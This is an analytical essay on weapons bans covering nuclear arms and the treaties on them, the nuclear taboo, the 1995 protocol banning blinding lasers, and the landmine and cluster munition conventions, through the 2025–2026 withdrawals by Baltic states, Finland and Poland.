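*2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*, from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before. This spending suggests that they still value these weapons highly, though some of it may reflect prestige or pressure from the arms industry instead of military need.

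Nuclear-armed states have also resisted special legal limits on the use of their weapons. When governments wrote new rules to protect civilians in 1977, Britain, France and the United States each declared that the rules did not apply to nuclear weapons, and several NATO allies without such weapons took the same view. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. As Watts notes, even the United States accepted that the general principles against indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering applied to nuclear weapons.

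South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them. The weapons had lost most of their value to the government, which was also preparing to negotiate the end of white rule.

### The two nuclear treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits who may have nuclear weapons. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear programmes. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not forbid them to use their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in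 2003.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises keep an advantage that it denies to other members, which helps explain why the five support it. Other states had reasons to accept it too. Many had no prospect of building a bomb or could rely on an ally's, and each was safer if its neighbours also went without.

Frustration at the slow pace of disarmament led other governments to write a complete ban. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (Kawasaki, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, 2026). The treaty took effect in January 2021 and forbids members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 members, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

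These 101 states are a majority of the world's countries, but Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists all nine nuclear-armed states among the absentees, along with NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American protection.

A nuclear-armed state that joined the treaty would have to give up its deterrent while its rivals kept theirs. It would also have to reject the reasoning on which it has based its security for decades. The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026). *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that members adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Consensus was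 easier to reach because no member has nuclear weapons.

Supporters hope the treaty will strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons until the states that have them find them embarrassing. So far those states have been moving away from disarmament. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and the president of the UN General Assembly said the world's stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads would probably grow.

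### Why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945

The claim predicts the refusal to ban nuclear weapons, because their military utility is so high. It is harder to explain why no state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No treaty binding on nuclear-armed states forbids such use, and several of these states have since fought long wars and lost some of them.

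In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald compares American decisions in four wars and attributes much of this restraint to a taboo. American leaders hardly questioned whether to use the bomb in 1945. During the Korean War, fear of public and allied outrage discouraged even officials who had no moral objection to using it. By the Vietnam War, some officials thought that using it would be wrong, and by the Gulf War of 1991, most leaders did not treat it as a serious option. Tannenwald gives much of the credit to peace movements and non-nuclear governments. Soviet diplomats also encouraged the stigma, partly because the United States had many more bombs in the early Cold War.

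Tannenwald's best evidence for the taboo comes from leaders who disliked it. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they needed to destroy it so that the United States could treat atomic bombs more like other weapons. They had no reason to invent an obstacle to their own policy. But the obstacle was other people's disapproval, which a leader might defy in a desperate war. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls non-use a tradition, which leaders follow largely to protect their reputations and could abandon if the stakes were high enough. Survey experiments in which many Americans approve of hypothetical nuclear strikes also suggest that the taboo is weaker than Tannenwald thinks.

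Deterrence is the simplest explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other. It explains less well why they and other nuclear powers did not use them against countries that had none. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons, and Britain fought Argentina for the Falkland Islands in 1982 with conventional forces alone. The fear of reprisals that Scharre and Lamberth emphasise may explain restraint towards North Vietnam, which had Soviet and Chinese support, but no nuclear power was likely to retaliate on Argentina's behalf.

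Another view is that nuclear weapons have few battlefield uses. In 1967, scientists advising the Pentagon studied using them in Vietnam. They found that enemy troops were usually too scattered to make good targets, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the Soviet Union or China supplied the other side with similar weapons. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study a nuclear attack on Iraqi forces in the desert. He recalled that it would have taken many small weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division. Nuclear weapons would have been even less useful in the Falklands, where Britain was trying to recover islands where its own citizens lived.

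But armies have sometimes thought nuclear weapons useful in battle. NATO kept thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in Europe during the Cold War, largely because it doubted it could stop a Soviet invasion without them. The low-utility explanation therefore fits guerrilla wars and small campaigns better than massed attacks.

Korea is more revealing than Vietnam because the military case for using the bomb was stronger. In late 1950, large Chinese forces forced the American-led army to retreat. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had only a handful and little ability to deliver them to American cities. President Harry Truman said publicly that he was considering using the bomb, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was so alarmed that he flew to Washington. Truman did not use it. Allied alarm supports Tannenwald's explanation, but American commanders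 also doubted that they could find good targets and wanted to save their bombs for a possible war in Europe.

Russia's restraint in Ukraine is similarly hard to interpret. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russian leaders have repeatedly hinted at using theirs since 2022. But the United States warned of catastrophic consequences, China publicly opposed nuclear use, and a few nuclear strikes might not have won the war.

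### The utility of having a weapon and of using it

A weapon's utility in possession is what a state gains by owning it, including the power to threaten others, and its utility in use is what the state gains by attacking with it. Nuclear weapons have enormous utility in possession but, in most of the wars their owners have fought, little utility in use. This explains why a state can refuse to give up a weapon it has not used for 80 years.

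In 1969 the American staff found that biological weapons had little value either for deterrence or in battle. Soviet leaders can hardly have wanted theirs for deterrence, since they denied having them, and a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Either they expected the weapons to be useful in a war, or the programme continued because it benefited the people running it.

A fair test should therefore judge possession bans by the utility of having a weapon and use bans by the utility of using it. By this test, the refusal of nuclear-armed states to disarm supports the claim about utility. Their non-use of the weapons does not refute the strong form of the claim, because no binding treaty prohibits them from using the weapons and doing so would seldom have been decisive. If the taboo on nuclear use counts as an unwritten ban, the Korean War is the hardest case for the claim,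 but Truman had too many other reasons to hold back for the case to clearly refute it.

The two kinds of utility are connected. A nuclear threat deters an enemy only if the enemy thinks the owner might carry it out, so a completely reliable taboo on using nuclear weapons would make them much less useful to own. This helps explain why most nuclear-armed states refuse even to promise not to use them first. China has made such a promise, and India has made one with exceptions, but either country could withdraw it.

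No nuclear-armed state has ever been about to be destroyed by an enemy without nuclear weapons, which would be the hardest test of the taboo on using them. Israel may have come closest in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan reportedly suggested preparing nuclear weapons for a possible demonstration. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, and within days Israel's conventional forces began to recover.

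## Blinding lasers

Unlike nuclear weapons, lasers designed to blind soldiers had injured almost nobody when governments banned them in 1995, and no army depended on them, so they were easy to give up. But because few people had seen these weapons, campaigners had to convince governments that they were horrible.

### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, so a fairly weak laser can destroy a person's sight in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that American companies began developing lasers as battlefield weapons in the mid-1970s, first for helicopters and later for soldiers to carry.

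Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* dates Sweden's first proposal for a ban to 1973. The campaign started in earnest in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested states objected and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

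Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Eye specialists, psychiatrists, soldiers and lawyers studied what lasers do to the eye and how blindness compares with other war injuries. They disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding soldiers with lasers, but most wanted a treaty on it. Government officials were harder to persuade. They readily accepted that armies should protect civilians, but many did not see why there should be limits on how badly a soldier could be hurt in battle.

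The campaigners got their opportunity when governments agreed to review the CCW. The governments wanted to discuss landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to get new weapons onto the agenda. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed having any protocol, but its objection could have been enough to stop one because the review conference was likely to require consensus.

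That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet said a major use was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System. The Army described it as a weapon against optical and electronic sights, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these weapons helped the campaign, because officials could no longer assume that blinding lasers were decades away.

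### Why the United States changed its mind

In May 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of the American laser programmes. Members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon, which reviewed its policy. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 of the rifle-mounted lasers and 25 training versions, the first part of a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and announced that the United States would support negotiations on a ban. On 5 October his deputy cancelled the programme.

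Blinding lasers seem to have had modest military utility. The contract is evidence that they had some, since people in the Army wanted 2,500 of them. But by some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding one. According to Human Rights Watch, it sent two types to the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and the person firing it may not know whether it has hit anyone. American forces already had guided weapons and excellent gunsights that could do most of the same work.

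Perry found little enthusiasm for blinding among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Lodal said this after the decision, when the Pentagon had reason to play down what it was giving up, but two decades of unfinished programmes also suggest that the military had little need for it.

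The United States also had reason to fear other countries' lasers. The Marine Corps warned that Marines who looked towards an enemy through binoculars already risked permanent blindness. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum that presents the ban as a model for one on autonomous weapons, quotes the Red Cross as telling delegates that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The American version was supposed to cost at least $85,000, so the Red Cross must have expected mass production to cut the price that far. If it was right, an army that relied on expensive optics would lose more from the spread of blinding lasers than it gained by having its own. The ban could therefore have served American interests even if nobody in the Pentagon found blinding repugnant.

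### What the protocol forbids and what it leaves

The review conference adopted CCW Protocol IV on 13 October 1995, and the protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. It forbids members to use, or transfer to anyone, laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, whether to the naked eye or to someone wearing glasses or contact lenses.

Much of the argument was over the word "specifically", which came from Perry's policy. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a state escape the ban by giving its weapon a second purpose. The Red Cross pressed delegates to remove the ambiguity, and the final text covers any laser with blinding as one of its combat functions.

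The protocol also defines permanent blindness as seriously disabling loss of sight that cannot be corrected or reversed. A person counts as seriously disabled if, using both eyes, they cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this test measures blurred vision, as in people with cataracts, and makes little sense for lasers, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number, and one said its weapons designers needed it.

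Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that a production ban would require inspections, and the conference left it out. A state can therefore lawfully make and store blinding lasers, as long as it does not use or transfer them.

The protocol does not forbid rangefinders or lasers that guide weapons, even if they blind someone by accident. Members must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid this, including training their soldiers. Lasers that only dazzle are also lawful, although experts at the Red Cross meetings doubted that anyone could make a laser certain to dazzle without blinding. A beam that dazzles a soldier at a long distance can blind one who is closer. The protocol also does not forbid lasers powerful enough to kill, unless their designers meant them to blind as well.

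The exception for attacks on "optical equipment" causes the most trouble. A laser can disable a camera without hurting the person watching its screen. But if a soldier is looking through binoculars, the beam passes through them into the soldier's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call this blindness accidental. Weeks after the conference, a US Army lawyer wrote that states had meant to prohibit only the blinding of soldiers in large numbers, and that blinding individuals was not illegal. Perry rejected this interpretation the following year.

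These exceptions meant that armies gave up little by accepting the ban. Japan, the Czech Republic and the European Union all supported it on condition that it did not interfere with other military lasers. Britain complained that one draft would have forced it to restrict its normal use of lasers, making its other weapons less accurate. Losing rangefinders, which do a different job from blinding weapons, would have hurt armies far more than losing the blinding weapons themselves. The substitutes for blinding weapons were dazzlers, anti-sensor lasers and ordinary bullets, all of which can stop a soldier from aiming.

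According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the conference had two main tasks, and in 1995 it completed only the protocol on lasers. Talks on landmines, which armies already used widely, broke down and continued into the next year.

### How campaigners created the horror

In September 1994 the Red Cross published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Campaigners had very few laser victims to show, so they relied on the existing stigma against gas.

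The comparison was medically inexact. Most of the men blinded by gas in that war recovered their sight, while laser damage to the retina is usually permanent. The photograph was still persuasive because people already knew how they were supposed to feel about it.

Red Cross experts also reported that sight provides 80 to 90 per cent of what people perceive, that doctors could do very little for an eye injured by a laser, and that sudden blindness often leads to severe depression. They expected lasers to increase soldiers' stress in battle, because the beam is silent and may be invisible. The World Medical Association, organisations of blind people and veterans' groups joined the campaign. The medical evidence fits Watts's observation that states are more willing to give up weapons whose wounds doctors cannot treat.

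Campaigners also warned about criminals, terrorists and repressive governments, bringing civilians into an argument that was mostly about soldiers. These warnings are hard to assess, since a treaty on war does little to stop a criminal from buying a laser.

### Is it worse to be blinded than killed?

American delegates often said it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Peters replies that conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they injure, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within 50 days. A laser aimed at the eyes would permanently blind most of the people it hit. Most of those people would have survived a conventional wound, and many would have recovered well. An army could also blind soldiers and then shoot them while they were helpless, in which case the laser would save no lives.

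Other arguments for the ban were weaker. Some of the Red Cross's experts said that an army may put a soldier out of action for the duration of a war, but not deliberately for life. Yet armies may lawfully kill, and US Army lawyers pointed out in 1988 that many ordinary wounds last long after a war ends. The laser expert Bengt Anderberg and his colleagues noted in 1992 that many countries executed criminals but none still blinded them. This shows that people react differently to blinding and killing, without justifying the difference.

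The ban can be justified on the grounds that a weapon which permanently disables most of its victims does more harm than its small military advantage can justify. This argument does not require believing that blindness is worse than death, which is hard to defend as a judgement about one person and which many blind people would find insulting. The argument is coherent, although it is somewhat at odds with a protocol that permits lasers to burn people to death. Delegates had little reason to discuss such lasers in 1995, when governments were developing high-energy lasers mainly to shoot down missiles.

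### The advantages and drawbacks of acting early

States have banned a few weapons before anyone used them on the battlefield, with mixed results. The bans on exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers are the more encouraging examples, while the 1899 ban on gas shells failed. The Red Cross and others overlooked the gas shells when they called blinding lasers the first weapon since 1868 to be banned this way.

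*A matter of time* (Percy and Renic 2025, *International Affairs*) examines what such early rules can achieve by comparing blinding lasers with exploding bullets and aerial bombing. Campaigns against weapons already in use can point to a shocking event, but campaigns against future weapons cannot, and they can easily seem exaggerated. Campaigners therefore have to create the shock, usually by comparing the new weapon with one that people already condemn. This was less necessary in 1868, when officials mostly had to persuade one another rather than the public.

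Early rules also depend on guesses about military utility. High expectations can help a ban as well as hurt it, as Britain's support in 1907 for a ban on aerial bombing showed. Percy and Renic accept that a ban still has the best chance when the weapon has low utility and faces a serious moral objection, but they argue that even a failed rule can shape later law. At The Hague in 1899, for example, the president of the commission discussing expanding bullets answered British objections by pointing out that Britain had approved similar wording in 1868.

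The part about borrowed stigma fits the laser campaign very well. The claim about later law is as hard to test here as it was for the early rules on bombing. All three cases also come from areas where states later wrote more law, and a study of early rules that were followed by no further law might be less encouraging. The laser protocol has led to only modest additions. In 2001 the CCW's members extended the convention to civil wars, as delegates in Vienna had wanted, but they have not added a ban on production.

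In a separate blog post, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Renic argues that the best time to regulate a weapon is when it seems about to be ready for battle. The history of blinding lasers supports this. In 1986 most governments did not take them seriously, and by 1996 the US Army might have been training soldiers to use them.

### Has anyone tested the ban?

Human Rights Watch overstated the case in 2015 when it said that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on some of its warships in the early 1980s, and Doswald-Beck counts it as a deployed blinding laser. In late 1989 a laser from a Soviet ship reportedly injured the eyes of an American airman. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy 1995) describes an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from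 an Iraqi bunker and instantly went blind. The Red Cross called him one of the first known victims of a blinding weapon, but an Iraqi rangefinder might have blinded him by accident.

Similar incidents have continued since the ban. In 2003 American officials reported that a laser in North Korea, possibly the Chinese model from the 1995 arms fair, had illuminated two US helicopters near the border. In 2018 the United States accused China of injuring two American airmen with lasers in Djibouti, and in 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. China denied wrongdoing in both cases. None of these incidents clearly broke the protocol, because they happened outside war and the reported injuries were minor or temporary, but they show that some states are willing to point lasers at people's eyes.

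The war in Ukraine may not be a better test, even though both sides belong to the protocol and could obtain powerful lasers. Soldiers there do much of their watching and aiming through drones, whose pilots look at screens. A laser can destroy a drone's camera but cannot reach its pilot's eyes, so blinding soldiers is probably less useful than it was in 1995.

Militaries have meanwhile invested in lasers that the protocol allows. The US Navy has fitted some destroyers with lasers that dazzle drones' sensors, and the United States, Israel and Britain have developed more powerful ones that burn through drones and other targets. Some of these lasers could blind a person at a considerable distance. A commander might therefore be able to blind enemy soldiers with a lawful laser, and outsiders would struggle to prove that he had meant to.

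## Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1995 conference that banned blinding lasers could not agree on antipersonnel mines. Two years later, 122 states signed a complete ban on the mines, and in 2008 a similar group of states signed a ban on cluster munitions. Both weapons were already part of many armies' stocks and war plans, which, on Watts's account, should have made them difficult to ban.

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or pulls a tripwire. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Both can kill civilians long after a war, because anyone can set off a mine and many submunitions do not explode when they land.

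### From rules on mines to a ban

The CCW's original protocol on mines, adopted in 1980, allowed their use but required armies to direct them at military targets, take precautions to protect civilians, and record minefields planned in advance. It did not apply to civil wars, in which armies and rebels laid huge numbers of mines in Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique. Even an army that followed the rules could leave a minefield that stayed dangerous after its fences fell down and its maps were lost.

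Red Cross surgeons and aid workers collected the evidence against mines. A small blast mine typically tears off a foot or leg and drives soil and bone fragments into what remains, so survivors need repeated operations. Widely quoted estimates in the mid-1990s were about 2,000 casualties a month and more than 100 million mines in the ground. Both were guesses from patchy records, and the US State Department later cut its own estimate of buried mines to between 60 and 70 million. But campaigners had real victims to show, while the campaign against blinding lasers had had almost none.

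Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992 to seek a complete ban. The CCW's members instead spent 1995 and early 1996 revising its existing protocol on mines. The revised protocol of May 1996 covered civil wars and required antipersonnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Mines laid outside fenced and guarded minefields also had to self-destruct within a set time. States could delay some of these requirements for nine years. Because the CCW works by consensus, the states that most wanted to keep mines could block anything stronger.

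In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that he ended it by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty banning antipersonnel mines. They negotiated the text outside the CCW, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. At the last round, in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay, and permission to keep the antipersonnel mines that protected its anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign.

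The Mine Ban Treaty took effect in March 1999. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, though they can ask for more time to clear it. Supporters of the ban got a much stronger treaty by negotiating outside the CCW, but China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas and the United States stayed out.

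### How useful were antipersonnel mines?

Commanders used antipersonnel mines to slow infantry, give warning of an attack and stop enemy engineers from lifting anti-tank mines by hand. In March 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study by a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden. He examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which these mines had played a major part in the outcome. Armies had seldom laid and recorded them as their manuals required, partly because doing so was slow and dangerous. The mines often injured the side that had laid them. A minefield did little unless soldiers watched it and could fire on anyone trying to cross. More than 50 serving and retired officers endorsed the study's conclusion that the humanitarian harm the mines caused far outweighed their limited military value.

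Critics objected that few weapons decide wars and that armies need many things that only help. Battle histories also rarely separate the effects of antipersonnel mines from those of the anti-tank mines laid beside them, so the lack of evidence could reflect poor records. The Red Cross was also already campaigning for a ban. In July 1997 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and regional commanders told Congress that mines were vital for protecting outnumbered troops, especially in Korea.

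These positions can be reconciled, because the study shows fairly convincingly that antipersonnel mines gave no decisive advantage, but not that a battalion defending a hill would be just as safe without them. The best later evidence is a 2002 report by American auditors, who found that US forces had scattered about 118,000 mines of all kinds in the 1991 Gulf War but found no evidence that the mines had caused any Iraqi casualties. However, that war lasted only a few weeks and was fought on open desert against an army that was mostly retreating.

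Governments' views of mines depended heavily on their neighbours. During the Cold War, NATO had planned to use mines to slow a Soviet advance through Germany. After 1991 that threat disappeared, and many European armies were more likely to encounter mines on a peacekeeping mission than to lay them, so they lost little militarily by giving them up. Most of the large countries that stayed out of the ban had a hostile border to guard or, in the case of the United States, an ally with one. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, and each destroyed about a million mines.

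The U.S. position also depended partly on whether the military could replace its landmines. President Bill Clinton said in 1998 that the United States would join the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives, but his successor dropped the commitment.

### The ban on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are more useful than ordinary shells against troops or vehicles spread over a wide area, because one cluster shell can cover ground that would otherwise take several ordinary ones. Opponents objected to where the submunitions fell and how many failed to explode. The United Nations estimated that Israel scattered up to four million submunitions over southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah, many of them in the last days.

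Some cluster submunitions had a self-destruct fuse that was supposed to leave about 1 per cent unexploded, but investigators in Lebanon found a failure rate closer to 10 per cent. This weakened the argument, made by Britain in particular, that states could keep the reliable types and ban the rest.

Norway started talks outside the CCW in 2007, after the CCW's members again failed to agree on negotiations. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. The British armed forces had wanted to keep two types of cluster munition, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled them during the conference. His decision is reasonable evidence that horror can outweigh military preferences when a weapon is useful but replaceable, though Britain did not badly need cluster munitions against any enemy it was fighting at the time.

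### Exceptions in the definitions

Neither treaty allows reservations, so states that wanted to keep a weapon had to get it excluded from the definition. The mine treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This excludes mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, including the widely used Claymore, which fires steel balls in one direction. It also excludes mines meant for vehicles, even if they have a device that explodes when someone tries to move them. Disturbing such a mine can kill a person in much the same way as stepping on an antipersonnel mine.

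The CCW's 1996 definition covered only mines "primarily" designed to be exploded by a person. The Ottawa text dropped that word so that a state could not escape the ban by giving a mine a second purpose. Delegates had argued over the word "specifically" in the laser protocol for the same reason.

The cluster convention exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy or disable itself. This allowed Germany, France and Sweden to keep artillery shells that release two submunitions to search for armoured vehicles. The exemption has a humanitarian reason, since two guided submunitions endanger fewer people than hundreds of unguided ones, but it also protected expensive weapons that supporters of the ban had just developed. Another article lets members fight alongside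 allies that still use cluster munitions.

### What the bans achieved

The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ninety-four countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines under the treaty, and 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Human Rights Watch (2024) also credits the treaty with reducing production and nearly ending transfers between states.

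The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, which fits Global Rift's claim that even the main absentees from the Mine Ban Treaty largely avoided using them for years. The claim does not fit Russia, which used them in Chechnya, or India and Pakistan, which laid huge numbers along their border during a crisis in 2001 and 2002.

Members have a better record. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) counts only a few known or alleged violations since 1999. Yemen admitted that its forces had laid mines in 2011, and Greece still has stocks that it should have destroyed by 2008. But most members have not fought a war in which mines would have helped them much.

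The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 members, according to the aid organisation DanChurchAid. Mines Action Canada reports that 42 of them have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and that there are no confirmed cases of a state using, producing or transferring the weapons after it joined. A conference paper (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) says that members have destroyed all the stocks they reported, and that 18 of the 28 members with contaminated land have declared it clear.

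The table gives annual casualty totals as first published by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaign's research project. The first column includes people injured by old submunitions and other unexploded ordnance, so the columns overlap.

| Year | Mines and unexploded ordnance | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,073 | 360 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 149 |
| 2022 | 4,710 | 1,172 |
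| 2023 | 5,757 | 219 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |

These figures are weak evidence of whether members obey the treaties. Myanmar, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, had 1,891 of the mine and ordnance casualties in 2025. Syria, also outside the treaty, had 1,602, many of them after people returned home when the civil war ended. Improvised mines were the largest cause of casualties in 2024, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), and armed groups that cannot join a treaty make most of these mines. Cluster munition casualties depend even more on a few wars. They more than tripled in 2025, and MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, reports that 87 per cent of the victims were civilians.

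### Mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine

Russia belongs to neither treaty and has used both weapons extensively since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine belongs to the mine treaty but not the cluster convention, so its use of cluster munitions broke no treaty ban.

The United States had criticised Russia's use of cluster munitions, but in July 2023 it began sending its own to Ukraine. President Joe Biden explained that Ukraine was running out of ordinary artillery shells and American stocks were also low. High-explosive shells could in principle have replaced cluster munitions, but there were not enough of them. Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions* counts at least seven American transfers by October 2024.

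Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. This probably did more than anything else to revive military interest in mines, but it is weaker evidence than it seems for the usefulness of antipersonnel mines, the type that is banned. Many of the mines were anti-tank mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty allows its members, including Ukraine, to use, and Russian artillery, helicopters and drones attacked the vehicles that the mines had stopped. Antipersonnel mines made it harder for Ukrainian engineers to clear a path on foot, but their separate effect is hard to judge.

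On 20 November 2024 the United States announced that it would give Ukraine antipersonnel mines, and it announced a second transfer on 2 December. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russian attacks now began with soldiers on foot instead of armoured vehicles, so Ukraine needed something to slow them down. The American mines need battery power to explode and become inert once the batteries run out. This reduces the danger to civilians but does not make the mines lawful for a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. The transfers also departed from an American moratorium on exports dating from 1992.

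Ukraine was suspected of using antipersonnel mines well before then. Human Rights Watch says Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate serious allegations that its forces had scattered small PFM mines the year before, but has published no findings. Human Rights Watch (2023) listed Ukraine among the states using antipersonnel mines. UN News (2025) describes signs of further Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. Posts by Ukrainian military units suggest that people in Ukraine are also making the mines. The scale of Ukraine's use is unclear, though certainly much smaller than Russia's. Russia's use does not release Ukraine from a treaty that forbids the mines in all circumstances.

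### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

On 18 July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until the end of the war. It relied on a general rule that lets a state suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". It argued that it had joined the treaty trusting the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994, and that the invasion had destroyed the basis for that decision.

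ICBL-CMC, the joint organisation of the mine and cluster munition campaigns, rejects this argument. It says another article of the same law of treaties shows that the rule does not apply in war. That article is less clear than ICBL-CMC suggests, because it leaves open questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The text of the mine treaty is a better answer. The states that negotiated it expected wars, allowed no reservations and provided that a member at war could not complete a withdrawal until the fighting ended. Ukraine had therefore promised not to use mines even if it was invaded.

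At their next annual meeting, members of the Mine Ban Treaty reaffirmed that Ukraine was still bound by it. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch complained that Ukraine had not submitted its yearly report on its stocks and asked it to return to full compliance. Few governments have wanted to put more pressure than this on a country under invasion.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first state to leave either treaty. Its withdrawal from the cluster convention took effect on 6 March 2025 (ICBL-CMC, *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). The government argued that it could no longer safely rule out weapons that Russia was using and that worked against large forces. Lithuania had declared that it never had any cluster munitions, so at first withdrawal only allowed it to buy some or host an ally's.

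Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country would also leave, though he said it faced no immediate military threat. The three Baltic states left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

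Some of their commanders had recently seen no need for the mines. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that anti-personnel mines were not a "critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons could do the same job or better. He also said that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry and that watching minefields around the clock would take too many people. The head of Estonia's forces, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country could defend itself without leaving the treaty.

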